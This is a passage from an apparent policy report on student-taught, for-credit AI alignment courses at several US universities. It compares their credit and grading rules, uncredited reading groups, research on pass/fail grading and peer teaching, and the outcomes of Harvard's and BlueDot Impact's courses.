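| Total | 60 hours | 60 hours | 30 hours |

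In the two-unit version, students have time to read one research paper a week but no criticism of it. They could read both if the course alternated between a paper one week and two or three shorter pieces from different sides the next. A beginner who can already program could use the 20 hours of project time to rerun a published experiment with a few changes, but designing a new one would be ambitious. The one-unit version has time for a short essay but no project.

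At 20 students a quarter, a course that ran in autumn, winter and spring would reach 60 students a year, or 80 if it also ran in summer, which is about 1 per cent of Stanford's undergraduates. A course offered once a year, as CS 21SI seems to be, reaches at most 20. Even if CS 21SI ran every spring from 2018 to 2025 and filled every place, it taught at most 160 people.

Anchorage Daily News reported that 100 students had completed the alignment club's introductory and intermediate discussions by July 2023, less than a year after they began. Under the credit rules, at most 60 of them could have earned units from a single class each quarter over three quarters, or 40 if the course ran only alongside the club's two sets of discussions. Unless STS offered several sections at once, at least 40 students, and perhaps 60 or more, took part without credit. The phrase "counted for course credit" may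 therefore mean that some students enrolled officially while many others had similar discussions with the same club.

Running more sections would let more students earn credit. Stanford's rules don't limit how many student-initiated courses one professor can sponsor, while Berkeley requires a dean's approval to sponsor several. There would probably be enough facilitators. Mukobi estimated that an organiser working ten hours a week could lead two reading groups of eight students, as well as holding individual meetings and running events. At that rate, four organisers could teach 64 students at a time. Giving all 64 credit would take four courses, each with its own proposal and a sponsor who had accepted responsibility for the grades.

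The club could instead run the groups without credit and take as many people as its organisers could handle. The cap also doesn't apply to regular classes, and Stanford's CS 120 is open to auditors if the classroom has space.

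## Student-taught courses under other universities' rules

At Berkeley and Stanford, a student teaches the course, a professor sponsors it, and it earns a few pass/fail units. Dartmouth College involves its faculty much more, while Carnegie Mellon University leaves almost everything to students. These differences would affect what an alignment course could assign and who would take it.

### Dartmouth's one-time seminars

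Dartmouth's faculty introduced student-initiated seminars in 1976. Under *Student-Initiated Seminars* in Dartmouth's 2023 catalogue, students find one or more faculty sponsors and write the syllabus in consultation with them. The council for the relevant academic division must approve the seminar before the Committee on Instruction, a faculty committee, can approve it for a single offering. The committee asks for a full account of the seminar, a reason for offering it, and an assurance that the sponsor has the time.

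The sponsor must take part regularly and assign the grades "in normal fashion", which presumably means letter grades. The seminar runs as a regular course with 6 to 16 students. If the department agrees in advance, it can count toward a major. The council and the committee can also let it count toward the college's general requirements.

This makes a Dartmouth seminar much more valuable to a student than a two-unit DeCal, which would probably affect who enrolled. A computer science student with a requirement to fill might take an alignment seminar out of mild curiosity, and a few indifferent or sceptical students would improve the discussions. Because of the minimum of six, five enthusiasts who wanted to study a narrow topic would have to find a sixth or meet without credit.

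Letter grades make it riskier for students to disagree with the grader, since a student who suspects that sceptical essays get Bs has a reason to write agreeable ones. Dartmouth addresses this by having the professor do the grading.

Student-taught courses don't have to be graded pass/fail. At Olin College, an engineering college in Massachusetts, students design and teach courses worth up to four credits. According to Olin College's *Student led courses*, the student instructors can choose letter grades, and a faculty adviser assigns the final grades. The University of Maryland lists a one-credit, student-led course on ethics in computer science with regular grading.

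A sponsor who attends regularly also knows more about the teaching than one who only signs off on the course. When Berkeley suspended its course on Palestine in 2016, no administrator had seen the facilitator teach, and the department had to defend him mainly by pointing to the syllabus. A Dartmouth sponsor could report whether an alignment facilitator had let students argue that the risks were exaggerated. Two faculty bodies would also have approved the course after considering its content, so an outside critic would find it harder to claim that nobody had checked it.

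These duties take a lot of the sponsor's time. Dartmouth doesn't define regular participation, but a sponsor who attended a two-hour seminar every week of a ten-week term would spend 20 hours in class. Marking two essays from each of 16 students, at half an hour an essay, would take another 16 hours. Meetings with the student organisers would add to those 36 hours, and a professor new to alignment would also have to learn enough to grade the essays fairly.

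The students also give up some control. They still propose the subject, but they have to agree on the syllabus with someone who will be in the room and will decide the grades. *Student/Faculty Partnerships to Teach Computing Ethics Beyond the Computer Science Classroom* (Muchuwa and Wilson, 2026) describes a machine ethics course at Franklin & Marshall College that a student and a professor planned together over a summer, meeting several times a week, and that the professor then taught. The 21 students in the course worked in groups with other professors to write ethics modules for those professors' classes. On a five-point scale, they gave an average of 4.89 for feeling respected by faculty but 3.78 for a fair division of responsibilities, the lowest score of the 17 items reported. Dartmouth's seminars are arranged differently, but they would probably produce the same kind of friction.

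The biggest obstacle for a student club at Dartmouth is that each approval covers only one offering. Preliminary proposals are due at least two terms ahead, so students who wanted to teach the seminar in two successive terms would have to propose the second run before the first had started. A proposal for spring has to reach the committee's chair during the autumn, so its reading list would be four to six months old when teaching began. Stanford's student-taught course on AI and social good ran for at least seven years as one group of students handed it to the next. At Dartmouth, each new group would have to win the faculty's approval again. The limit of 16 students is also too small for a club that wants to introduce a whole campus to the subject.

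It is unclear how many seminars students have run under these rules, or whether any has dealt with AI.

### Carnegie Mellon's student-run college

Carnegie Mellon University's Student College, or StuCo, dates from 2001. Any student can join the Executive Committee that governs it. The committee interviews prospective teachers and decides whether to approve them. Both undergraduates and graduate students can teach. This would suit alignment, since a doctoral student researching the subject could offer a course without first persuading a professor to sponsor it.

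According to Carnegie Mellon University's *Teach a Course*, an application to teach a StuCo course must include a course description, a week-by-week syllabus, a meeting time and an estimated class size. Applicants can also mention faculty support and their own qualifications, but don't have to. Students who pass the course and students who teach it each receive three units. Carnegie Mellon's *Course Management* defines a unit as one hour of work a week and equates three units with one ordinary semester credit hour, so a StuCo course is worth about as much as a one-unit DeCal at Berkeley.

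Carnegie Mellon University counts units from its student-taught courses as free electives, and a student can use at most nine of them, or three courses, toward a degree. The university says it gives credit "to legitimize the intellectual endeavor" and to make instructors and students take the course seriously. It says it doesn't want students to enrol just to collect units.

StuCo differs most from the other schemes in grading. Its teachers are the instructors of record and enter the grades. Carnegie Mellon University's *Instructor Information* requires them to give a staff administrator access to the course to monitor grade entry. This seems to be an administrative check, since the administrator has no evident duty to read students' work. The university gives the credit, but no professor is responsible for it, so StuCo courses barely count as student-taught credit courses in the usual sense.

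The committee does some of what a sponsor would do. It approves in advance how each teacher will evaluate students. During the term a member observes the class and fills in a standard form, and students evaluate the teacher at the midpoint and the end. A StuCo course is supposed to have at least one outside observer, which Berkeley's rules don't guarantee. But the observer is another student, who may know nothing about the subject. Anyone promoting a cause could also join the committee, and StuCo's published rules don't mention conflicts of interest.

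Compulsory training is minimal. Carnegie Mellon University's *Planning Your StuCo Course* recommends, but doesn't require, the tutorials that the university's teaching centre provides for professors. The university's older *Student College Contract* (2019) requires teachers to attend a meeting at the start of the semester.

The content rules are looser than Berkeley's. Every course needs a midterm and a final, but either can be a presentation or a project. The rules don't require scholarly reading, and the planning guide suggests that a video may sometimes engage students better than reading or a lecture. A good facilitator of an alignment course would assign research papers, but the committee would have no written standard for objecting to one who assigned only forum posts and recorded talks.

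Time is a tighter limit. Three hours a week for 14 weeks is 42 hours. StuCo's attendance policy uses classes of 50 and 110 minutes as examples, and the choice between them would determine how much reading an alignment course could assign. Both versions of the course below are invented, and both set aside ten hours for the midterm and final.

| | 50-minute class | 110-minute class |
|---|---|---|
| Time in class | 11.7 hours | 25.7 hours |
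| Midterm and final | 10 hours | 10 hours |
| Time left for reading | 20.3 hours | 6.3 hours |
| Reading per week | About 1 hour 27 minutes | About 27 minutes |

The shorter class leaves enough time each week for one fairly short paper, or an essay and a reply to it. With the longer class, students would have to do most of the reading together in class. That might work better for a technical subject, because someone could explain the hard parts as they came up, but it makes students rely more on the facilitator's interpretation.

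Attendance largely decides who passes. Most courses have 13 or 14 meetings, and students with more than two unexcused absences must receive no credit. This rule gives a dissenting student some protection, since a facilitator can't easily manipulate a count of absences, though it doesn't prevent an unfair mark on the final. A student who thought an alignment facilitator had failed their essay because of its conclusion could complain to the course administrator, but no sponsor would have already agreed to supervise the grading.

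A StuCo course also can't duplicate one that the university already offers. The committee might reject a student proposal on attacks against safety training because the professors' course on trustworthy AI already covers such attacks. An introduction to the arguments about alignment for undergraduates in any field would have a better chance.

Repeating a course is easier than at Dartmouth. Students send the committee an updated copy of the old application and don't need another interview, although the 2019 contract still called for returning teachers, or their successors, to be available for one. Readings can still go out of date because applications are due early. The deadline for spring 2026 was 12 September 2025, about four months before classes began and more than seven before they ended. But teachers must upload a syllabus again at the start of every term, which gives them a chance to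 update it.

StuCo is also stricter about money than the schemes that require a professor. Its 2019 contract required the Executive Committee, which allocates up to $30 a course, to approve any source of funding. Under that contract, a grant like the $10,000 that Berkeley's effective altruism course gave away in 2015 would have needed the committee's approval. The rule probably wouldn't cover a general grant to the club behind a course, which is how most outside money reaches alignment groups.

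### Duke's limits on selection and recruitment

Students traditionally teach Duke University's house courses in residence halls, but the rules for faculty supervision are precise. Duke's *House Courses* requires approval from the sponsor's department and a faculty Committee on Courses. The sponsor must demonstrate expertise in the topic, attend at least two classes, one of them in the first three weeks, and meet the student instructors at least once before the term and four times during it. If each meeting took half an hour and each class an hour and a half, the minimum would be five and a half hours, a small fraction of the time a Dartmouth sponsor might put in. The expertise rule would be harder to meet, because it would rule out a friendly professor from another field, who might sponsor an alignment course at Berkeley.

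First-time instructors must also take a half-credit course on college teaching. They get no credit for teaching their own.

Two of Duke's other rules would affect a student alignment club. Instructors may not limit enrolment to students with particular backgrounds or interests, or ask anyone to withdraw, so a facilitator couldn't choose the applicants who seemed most committed. A house course also may not "serve as required training for subsequent courses or activities", so a Duke club couldn't copy Berkeley's alignment research programme in requiring newcomers to take a course like the AI safety DeCal. These rules make it harder to use a credit course as the first stage of recruitment, though they don't stop a facilitator from pressing a view in class.

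House courses also can't focus mainly on skills, so a course on how to run alignment experiments probably wouldn't be allowed. Students could still do some coding, because the final assignment can be a program with a written analysis. The final has to be equivalent to a 1,500-word paper, and reflective journals don't qualify.

Students do at least four hours of work a week outside class. With twelve 90-minute meetings, that makes at least 66 hours over 12 weeks for half a course credit, compared with 45 hours for one Berkeley unit. If the final paper took 12 hours, students would have three hours a week for reading, enough for a research paper and a critic's reply to it. The Committee on Courses has to approve any change to the syllabus, which is a drawback for a fast-moving subject because a facilitator would need its approval to add a paper published during the term.

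### Where students have taught alignment for credit

A search of Carnegie Mellon's StuCo, Duke's house courses, UCLA's Undergraduate Student Initiated Education and Maryland's Student Initiated Courses turned up no course on alignment or AI safety. Neither Duke's full course descriptions for spring 2025 nor its tentative list for autumn 2026 includes one. An index of UCLA's seminars from 2007 to 2025 has no such title in any department from African American Studies to Psychology, a range that includes computer science, engineering and philosophy. The evidence for Maryland is weaker. *AI Education at UMD* lists AI-related courses across the university and includes only one student-initiated course, on machine learning for the life sciences, but the university invites professors to send in courses missing from the list.

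UCLA's *USIE Seminars (2007–2011) Topical Index* (2026), which covers more years than its title suggests, lists student-taught seminars on artificial intelligence in 2010, AI and consciousness in 2019, and introductory machine learning in 2022. The closest to alignment was an introduction to AI ethics in 2020. *Introduction to AI Ethics*, a page on the student review site Bruinwalk, describes it as a one-unit, pass/fail seminar that met for an hour a week. Aaron Hui facilitated it, with Yutao He as faculty mentor.

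The seminar covered classical and modern ethical theory and then six principles for AI that Microsoft had identified: fairness, inclusiveness, reliability, transparency, privacy and accountability. Only reliability comes close to the question of whether a system pursues the aims its designers intended. The course description mentions no assignments but names several organisations that students would learn about, including an AI and robotics ethics society and a programme at UCLA's law school. So a facilitator with no apparent interest in alignment also took a framework from an outside body, a company that sells AI, and introduced students to groups they might join. Critics who object to either practice in alignment courses would have to object to it here too.

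No single rule easily explains the lack of alignment courses elsewhere. A shortage of sponsors is a plausible obstacle at Duke and Maryland, where a course needs one, but StuCo doesn't require a sponsor and still seems to have had no such course. Students there may have lost interest once professors began teaching related material, or the clubs may have decided that three units weren't worth the paperwork. The published lists don't show which explanation is right. So far, there is good evidence that students have taught alignment or AI safety for credit only at Berkeley and Stanford.

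The table sets the three schemes described here beside those two.

| Scheme | Who approves | Grading | Credit per course | Limits | Counts toward requirements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dartmouth | Divisional council, then Committee on Instruction | Sponsor assigns normal grades | A regular course | 6 to 16 students; one offering per approval | Yes, with prior approval |
| Carnegie Mellon | Student-run Executive Committee | Student teacher assigns pass or no credit | 3 units (about 1 semester credit hour) | 9 units toward a degree | As free electives |
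| Duke | Department, then Committee on Courses | Sponsor submits satisfactory or unsatisfactory | Half a course credit | 18 students; 2 courses toward a degree | Toward graduation only |
| Berkeley | Sponsor and department chair | Sponsor awards Passed or Not Passed | Usually 1 or 2 units | 16 units toward a degree | Toward total units |
| Stanford | Sponsor and department | Instructor of record gives Satisfactory or No Credit | 1 or 2 units | 20 students | As activity units |

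## The same subject without credit and with a professor

Alignment is also taught in reading groups run by student clubs, which carry no credit, and in university credit courses taught by researchers. Students lead both DeCals and reading groups, so comparing the two gives a fairly clear idea of what credit adds. Comparing a DeCal with a researcher's course gives a less clear idea of what a more expert teacher adds, because the researcher's course usually also has letter grades, paid assistants and more hours.

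### Reading groups at MIT and Carnegie Mellon

MIT AI Alignment, a student group, runs an eight-week introduction called AI Safety Fundamentals, after the widely used course of that name. According to the group's *Get Involved*, about ten participants and two facilitators meet weekly during term, and the group provides dinner. Facilitators assign no work outside the meetings. The group puts the commitment at two hours a week, so the programme takes 16 hours, just over a third of the 45 hours of work in one Berkeley unit.

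The topics are close to those of a credit course. MIT AI Alignment's spring 2026 curriculum, *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026), starts with a self-paced introduction to machine learning, which is presumably optional since the group assigns no outside work. Eight topics follow, including reward misspecification (developers rewarding something other than what they meant), deception by models, ways to oversee advanced systems, interpretability and governance. The last topic is research and careers. If each topic fills one meeting, this one takes an eighth of the programme, which would be harder to defend in a course that awards credit.

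Carnegie Mellon's group works almost the same way. Carnegie AI Safety Initiative's *AI Alignment Reading Group* (2025) describes eight weeks of two-hour sessions, again 16 hours in total, with no preparation because participants read during the meeting. The agenda for the opening session, *AI, AGI, AI Safety*, allots 20 minutes to introductions and a survey, 30 to what AI is and can do, and 35 to intelligence and goals. Half an hour of that last part goes to *The Superintelligent Will*, an essay by the philosopher Nick Bostrom on what a highly intelligent system might want, which is probably just enough time to read it. The organisers listed another 50 minutes of material on catastrophic risks "if time permits", but only 35 minutes were left.

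| Course | Meetings | Work outside meetings | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT reading group | 16 hours | None | 16 hours |
| Carnegie Mellon reading group | 16 hours | None | 16 hours |
| One-unit Berkeley course, one hour a week for 12 weeks | 12 hours | 33 hours | 45 hours |
| Stanford's CS 120, three units | 24 hours | 66 hours | 90 hours |

The reading groups meet for more hours in total than the one-unit course does, but they have to fit the reading into their meetings. If a third of each meeting goes to reading, participants read for a little over five hours in all. Students in a one-unit course can read for 24 hours and still have nine hours left for an essay.

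### What credit adds and what it costs

Credit mainly adds homework and a reason to hand it in on time. UC Berkeley's faculty-run interpretability group allows a close comparison, because people attend the same meetings with or without credit. UC Berkeley scheduled 15 meetings of an hour and a half in spring 2026, or 22.5 hours. Two units of credit require 90 hours of work. If the reading takes three hours a week, it accounts for another 45 hours, which leaves 22.5 for the group project required for credit. Someone who attends every meeting and does all the reading without enrolling therefore does three-quarters of the work. They can also skip a week's paper without consequences, and many people with other deadlines probably would.

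A reading group can offer rewards other than credit. MIT AI Alignment expects applicants for membership to have completed the introduction or have equivalent experience. Members get computing resources, meetings with researchers and an office they can use at any hour. These benefits may be worth more than a pass on a transcript to a student who wants to work in the field.

The main drawback of offering credit is that a course takes longer to set up. Applications for MIT's autumn 2026 programme closed on 23 September, and the first meetings were due the following week. A Berkeley facilitator would have had to file the syllabus for an autumn course in about April. Reading groups can also change their plans more easily. Carnegie Mellon's group posted five agendas between 7 February and 28 March 2025, which cover seven of its eight planned topics because the organisers combined some weeks. The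 group may have held other meetings without posting agendas. A DeCal facilitator who combined sessions like this would need to make up the lost hours elsewhere to match the worksheet.

Organisers of credit courses can sometimes choose their participants. Duke forbids facilitators to select students by interest, but some Berkeley facilitators do it. The Harvard student group that runs the uncredited *Introductory Technical AI Safety Fellowship* has accepted around half of more than a hundred applicants each semester. Harvard's credit course on AI safety was more selective. The professor, Boaz Barak, required applicants to submit a "homework zero" (*AI Safety Course Intro Blog*, Windows on Theory, 2025), and 274 people filled in an interest form for a class of about 70, according to the head teaching assistant's *Reflections on TA-ing Harvard’s first AI safety course*. Credit does restrict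 who can come from outside the university, whereas MIT's reading group is open to anyone, with preference given to MIT students.

Organising a group takes a lot of time even without credit. In *I made an AI safety fellowship what I wish I knew*, an organiser in Christchurch, New Zealand, estimates that an eight-week course with around nine people attending each week took about 150 hours of work. At Berkeley's rate of hours per unit, that is more than three units. A facilitator teaching for credit would also have to fill in forms, attend training and mark assignments.

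MIT's group describes its facilitators as "top" members with experience in AI safety research. This is the group's own account, but the group at least treats knowledge of the subject as a qualification. Berkeley leaves it to the sponsor to judge whether student teachers know the subject well enough.

### What Stanford's CS 120 can demand

CS 120, Introduction to AI Safety, is the closest professional equivalent to a student-taught introduction. Its teacher, Max Lamparth, is a researcher rather than a professor. Stanford lists the autumn 2025 course at three units, with two teaching assistants and two 80-minute classes a week. Guests from universities, AI companies and a research organisation taught six of its 18 classes.

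Students in CS 120 have seven days to submit each weekly quiz on the lectures and required readings. According to Stanford (2025), the final project counts for a third of the grade and the quality of two peer reviews for a twelfth. Attendance is mandatory except at a few optional sessions. Projects can be experiments, literature reviews or policy recommendations, but students must cite work beyond the course readings. Graders therefore have to know the literature well enough to tell whether a student has found the right papers.

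A student-taught course could copy all these assignments, but pass/fail grading would make the project much less important. Suppose quizzes make up the rest of the CS 120 grade, which would be seven-twelfths. A student who averages 85 per cent on the quizzes and peer reviews then has about 57 points out of 100 before the project. To reach 86, the bottom of the A-minus range, they need 88 per cent on the project. To reach 66, the bottom of the C-minus range and the minimum for a pass at Berkeley, they need only 28 per cent. A student with full marks on everything else could skip the project and still pass.

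If facilitators made a satisfactory project a condition of passing, they would have to decide what "satisfactory" means and be prepared to fail classmates who fall short. Getting students to do the project well would be even harder. Peer review has the same problem, since facilitators can easily check that a student wrote two reviews but can't use a pass/fail grade to reward good ones.

CS 120 also gives students more time. Stanford limits a student-initiated course to two units, or 60 hours, so a facilitator who copied the syllabus would have to cut a third of the work.

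### What pass/fail grading does to effort and learning

The calculation above assumes that students do no more than they need to, but the best experiment available suggests that most do much more. In *15-Point versus pass/fail grading in orthodontic education*, Bialas, Schmid and colleagues (2024) randomly divided 139 German dental students making orthodontic appliances into two groups. One group received marks out of 15. The other learned only whether each step was good enough, while supervisors secretly marked their work on the same scale.

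The graded students averaged 11.22 points and the pass/fail students 10.94, a gap of about a quarter of a standard deviation that could easily be chance (p = 0.13). In one of the three courses the gap was larger, 10.93 against 10.14, and statistically significant. A pass required only four points, so the pass/fail students did far more than the minimum. The trial may slightly understate the effect of grades, because the pass/fail group included more women, and women did better overall. Supervisors also signed off every step, which gave students much more regular feedback than a weekly discussion class does.

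Dental students need these skills for their profession, whereas a student who takes an alignment course out of curiosity can more easily neglect it. *Pass-fail grading in a theoretical course* reports a trial closer to that situation. It compared two successive cohorts of a psychology course at Utrecht University, one graded normally and the other pass/fail, with the same marking criteria. Average engagement and retention of knowledge did not change, but motivation fell slightly. Some students said they put their graded courses first. This is likely to happen in a student-taught course too, since it is usually the only pass/fail course in a student's timetable. The summary doesn't give the number of students, and two cohorts can differ for reasons other than grading.

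Other evidence suggests that pass/fail grading has little or no downside. York University quotes a 2017 study by Roberts and colleagues in which postgraduate psychology students got lower marks under pass/fail but still met the course's objectives very well. Chamberlin, Yasué and Chiang (2023), in *The Impact of Grades on Student Motivation*, found that letter grades did not increase academic motivation compared with pass/fail and a written evaluation. Facilitators could easily adopt written evaluations, which would take five hours for a class of 20 at 15 minutes a student.

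Medical schools have studied pass/fail grading most. Iyer, Hayes and colleagues (2025), in *Should Medical School Grading Be Tiered or Pass/Fail?*, reviewed 40 articles, 22 of them empirical. They found relatively good support for the claim that pass/fail grading before students start hospital work improves their short-term well-being without harming their performance. The effects on motivation and learning during hospital training remained uncertain. The empirical studies scored between 8.5 and 13.5 out of 18 for quality. Medical students also face licensing exams later, which give them a reason to learn regardless of their course grade. Alignment students have no similar incentive unless they hope to join a research programme.

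Pass/fail grading can also change how examiners behave. In 2018, Aalborg University in Denmark switched some medical exams from graded to pass/fail and others from pass/fail to graded. Modrau, Kirk and colleagues (2025) analysed 7,164 of these exams in *Pass/Fail Versus Tiered Grades and Academic Performance in Undergraduate Medical Education*. Students failed 3.3 per cent of the pass/fail exams and 2.0 per cent of the graded ones. The gap was no longer statistically significant when the researchers counted the lowest passing grade as a fail, which suggests that examiners who couldn't award a bare pass failed some borderline students instead. Grades on the final licensing exam showed no trend between 2019 and 2023.

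A facilitator is unlikely to be as strict as Aalborg's examiners, who were academic staff assessing future doctors, because a facilitator assesses classmates, some of whom may be friends or future members of the club. Students may also work less if nearly everyone expects to pass. Lawrence University's *Making the Grade* (2010) quotes a study of 12 quarters of course evaluations at the University of California, San Diego. In the same course with the same instructor, average study time was about 50 per cent lower when students expected an average grade of A than when they expected a C. If an easy pass had the same effect on a one-unit alignment course, students would do about 16.5 of the 33 hours of outside work. The study was about letter grades, so this is only an illustration, but it shows why a generous pass mark could matter more than the pass/fail system itself.

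### Learning from students and from faculty

Students seem to teach nearly as well as faculty when somebody else has decided what to teach. The strongest evidence comes from a university that randomly assigned students to instructors for tutorials, the small classes that accompany lectures. Feld, Salamanca and Zölitz (2022), in *Students are almost as effective as professors in university teaching*, found that an instructor's academic rank had no relation to students' current or later performance and only a weak positive relation to students' course evaluations. In the 2017 version of the paper, they also found that student instructors were almost as effective as senior ones when measured by students' later results in the labour market.

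Feld and colleagues thought that a university could use moderately more student instructors without harming anyone, but that using only student instructors would probably lead to worse results. A tutorial group still has a professor's lectures, reading list and exam, whereas the facilitators of a student-taught credit course provide the equivalent of all of these themselves.

Research in medical education gives similar results, with similar limits. *Near-Peer Tutor*, a meta-analysis of teaching by slightly more advanced students, pooled six studies that measured knowledge, with 1,206 students taught by near-peers and 628 taught by experts. The difference was 0.08 (confidence interval −0.19 to 0.34), so the average effect was close to zero. Results varied widely between studies (I², a measure of inconsistency, was 80 per cent), so near-peer teaching may have worked well in some places and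 badly in others.

The subject seems to make a difference. *Peer teachers as ultrasound instructors?*, a review of courses in which students taught one another to use ultrasound, found six direct comparisons with faculty. Five showed equal results and one favoured the student teachers. In one study, however, experts seemed to teach the basic principles and physics better, because the student teachers skipped the theory to give everyone more time with the scanner. An alignment facilitator might also skip the theory and go straight to running code, or might spend every week on arguments about the future. A sponsor who knew the field could correct either tendency.

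Student teachers in these studies often had far more preparation and supervision than a DeCal facilitator gets. Berkeley requires first-time facilitators to attend one workshop. *A meta-analysis of peer-assisted learning on examination performance* covers 13 studies with 2,003 students. In one of them, student tutors had 80 hours of training over two weeks to teach the examination of newborn babies, and their students' results did not differ significantly from those of students taught by a senior lecturer.

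Preparing student teachers also takes faculty time. In *The efficacy of peer teaching for medical microbiology lectures*, students did about as well on topics taught by their peers as on topics taught by faculty. But faculty spent 44 hours outside class preparing for the peer teaching in 2013, compared with 16 hours for their own lectures, and the gap was about as large in the next two years. A sponsor who meets a facilitator for half an hour a week over 12 weeks spends six hours. So some of the evidence that students can match faculty comes from teaching that took faculty more work than usual, and it can't show that a lightly supervised course would do as well.

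None of these studies tested whether undergraduates choose good readings. Choosing them may be the hardest part of teaching alignment, because the literature is scattered and experts disagree about what matters.

### What students thought of Harvard's course

Harvard (2025) published student evaluations of Barak's autumn 2025 course on AI safety, with responses from 44 of the 65 students. The 35 who rated the course overall gave it an average of 4.43 out of 5, compared with 3.99 for the department. Students rated the feedback on their work 3.59, slightly below the department's average, even though the course had a professor and four teaching assistants. They reported about five and a half hours of work a week outside class, twice what the one-unit Berkeley course in the table requires.

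The evaluation asked whether the course had affected students' plans for study or work. Of the 32 who answered, 18 (56 per cent) said "very much so" or "quite a bit", and one said not at all. If the course affected the plans of nobody who skipped the question, the share would be 28 per cent of the class. Even that lower figure is hard to interpret, because Barak had admitted students interested enough to replicate a research result before the course began.

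Of the 29 students who answered, 27 felt comfortable expressing their views on controversial topics. One student complained that the course took "current industry work on AI safety as gospel", left too little time for discussion, and discouraged controversy by putting recordings of almost every class on YouTube. Barak also works at OpenAI. After the course, one student considered AI safety the world's most important problem, while another took some risks more seriously but still thought that AI was a normal technology whose main harms would be things like scams and job losses. A professor's course can thus attract the complaint that critics might make about a student-taught one, even when most of the class feels free to disagree.

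Undergraduates made up about half the class, and the head teaching assistant thought the course would not have gone as well with them alone. The course put little emphasis on grades, enforced the reading lightly, and relied on students who wanted to learn. A pass/fail course works in a similar way, but Harvard had screened its students and reimbursed groups up to about $500 for a final project.

DeCal facilitators also evaluate their courses, but nobody has to publish the results. If facilitators of an alignment course asked Harvard's questions about workload, feedback and freedom to disagree, and published the answers, outsiders could compare the two courses directly. The ratings would show whether students liked the course, but to find out what they had learned, facilitators would need to give the same short test in the first and last weeks.

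### What happened to BlueDot Impact's students

BlueDot Impact, the organisation behind the original AI Safety Fundamentals, has tried to measure what its students did afterwards. It offered places on its 2022 alignment course to 342 of 450 applicants, and estimates that 18 of the 342 were working on AI safety when it accepted them. About two years later, its staff used a January 2024 alumni survey and people's online profiles to count how many were working on AI safety roughly full-time, and found 123, or 36 per cent.

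Most of that increase would probably have happened anyway. Of the 105 additional people, 85 had already said they wanted to work on AI safety and had tentative plans to do so. The other 20 had expressed no such interest when they applied, and the staff believe that most of them would not be in the field without the course. These 20 are about 6 per cent of the people who received offers. The course cost roughly £150,000, or about £440 a student and £7,500 for each of the 20.

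Even the figure of 20 is a judgement, because BlueDot's own staff decided which careers the course had changed, relying partly on what former students told them. BlueDot had no control group, so it can't tell how many similar people entered the field without taking the course. Someone with no career plans in early 2022 might have become interested in AI anyway when ChatGPT appeared that November. The staff also had little idea who had attended or done the reading in 2022, so they couldn't check whether people who participated more were more likely to enter the field.

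The number of students who go on to work on alignment would also be a strange way to judge a university course. BlueDot set out to motivate people to do that work, so someone who learned the arguments and sensibly rejected them counts as a failure by that measure, even though a university awarding credit should consider that student a success.

Oversubscribed courses could produce better evidence with little extra work. If 50 students applied for the 20 places in a Stanford student-initiated course, the facilitator could draw the names at random and later compare the 20 with the 30 who did not get a place. One course would be too small to show much, because doubling the share of students who enter the field from 10 to 20 per cent would mean four people instead of two. Ten such courses would have 200 students to compare with 300, enough to detect a difference of that size.
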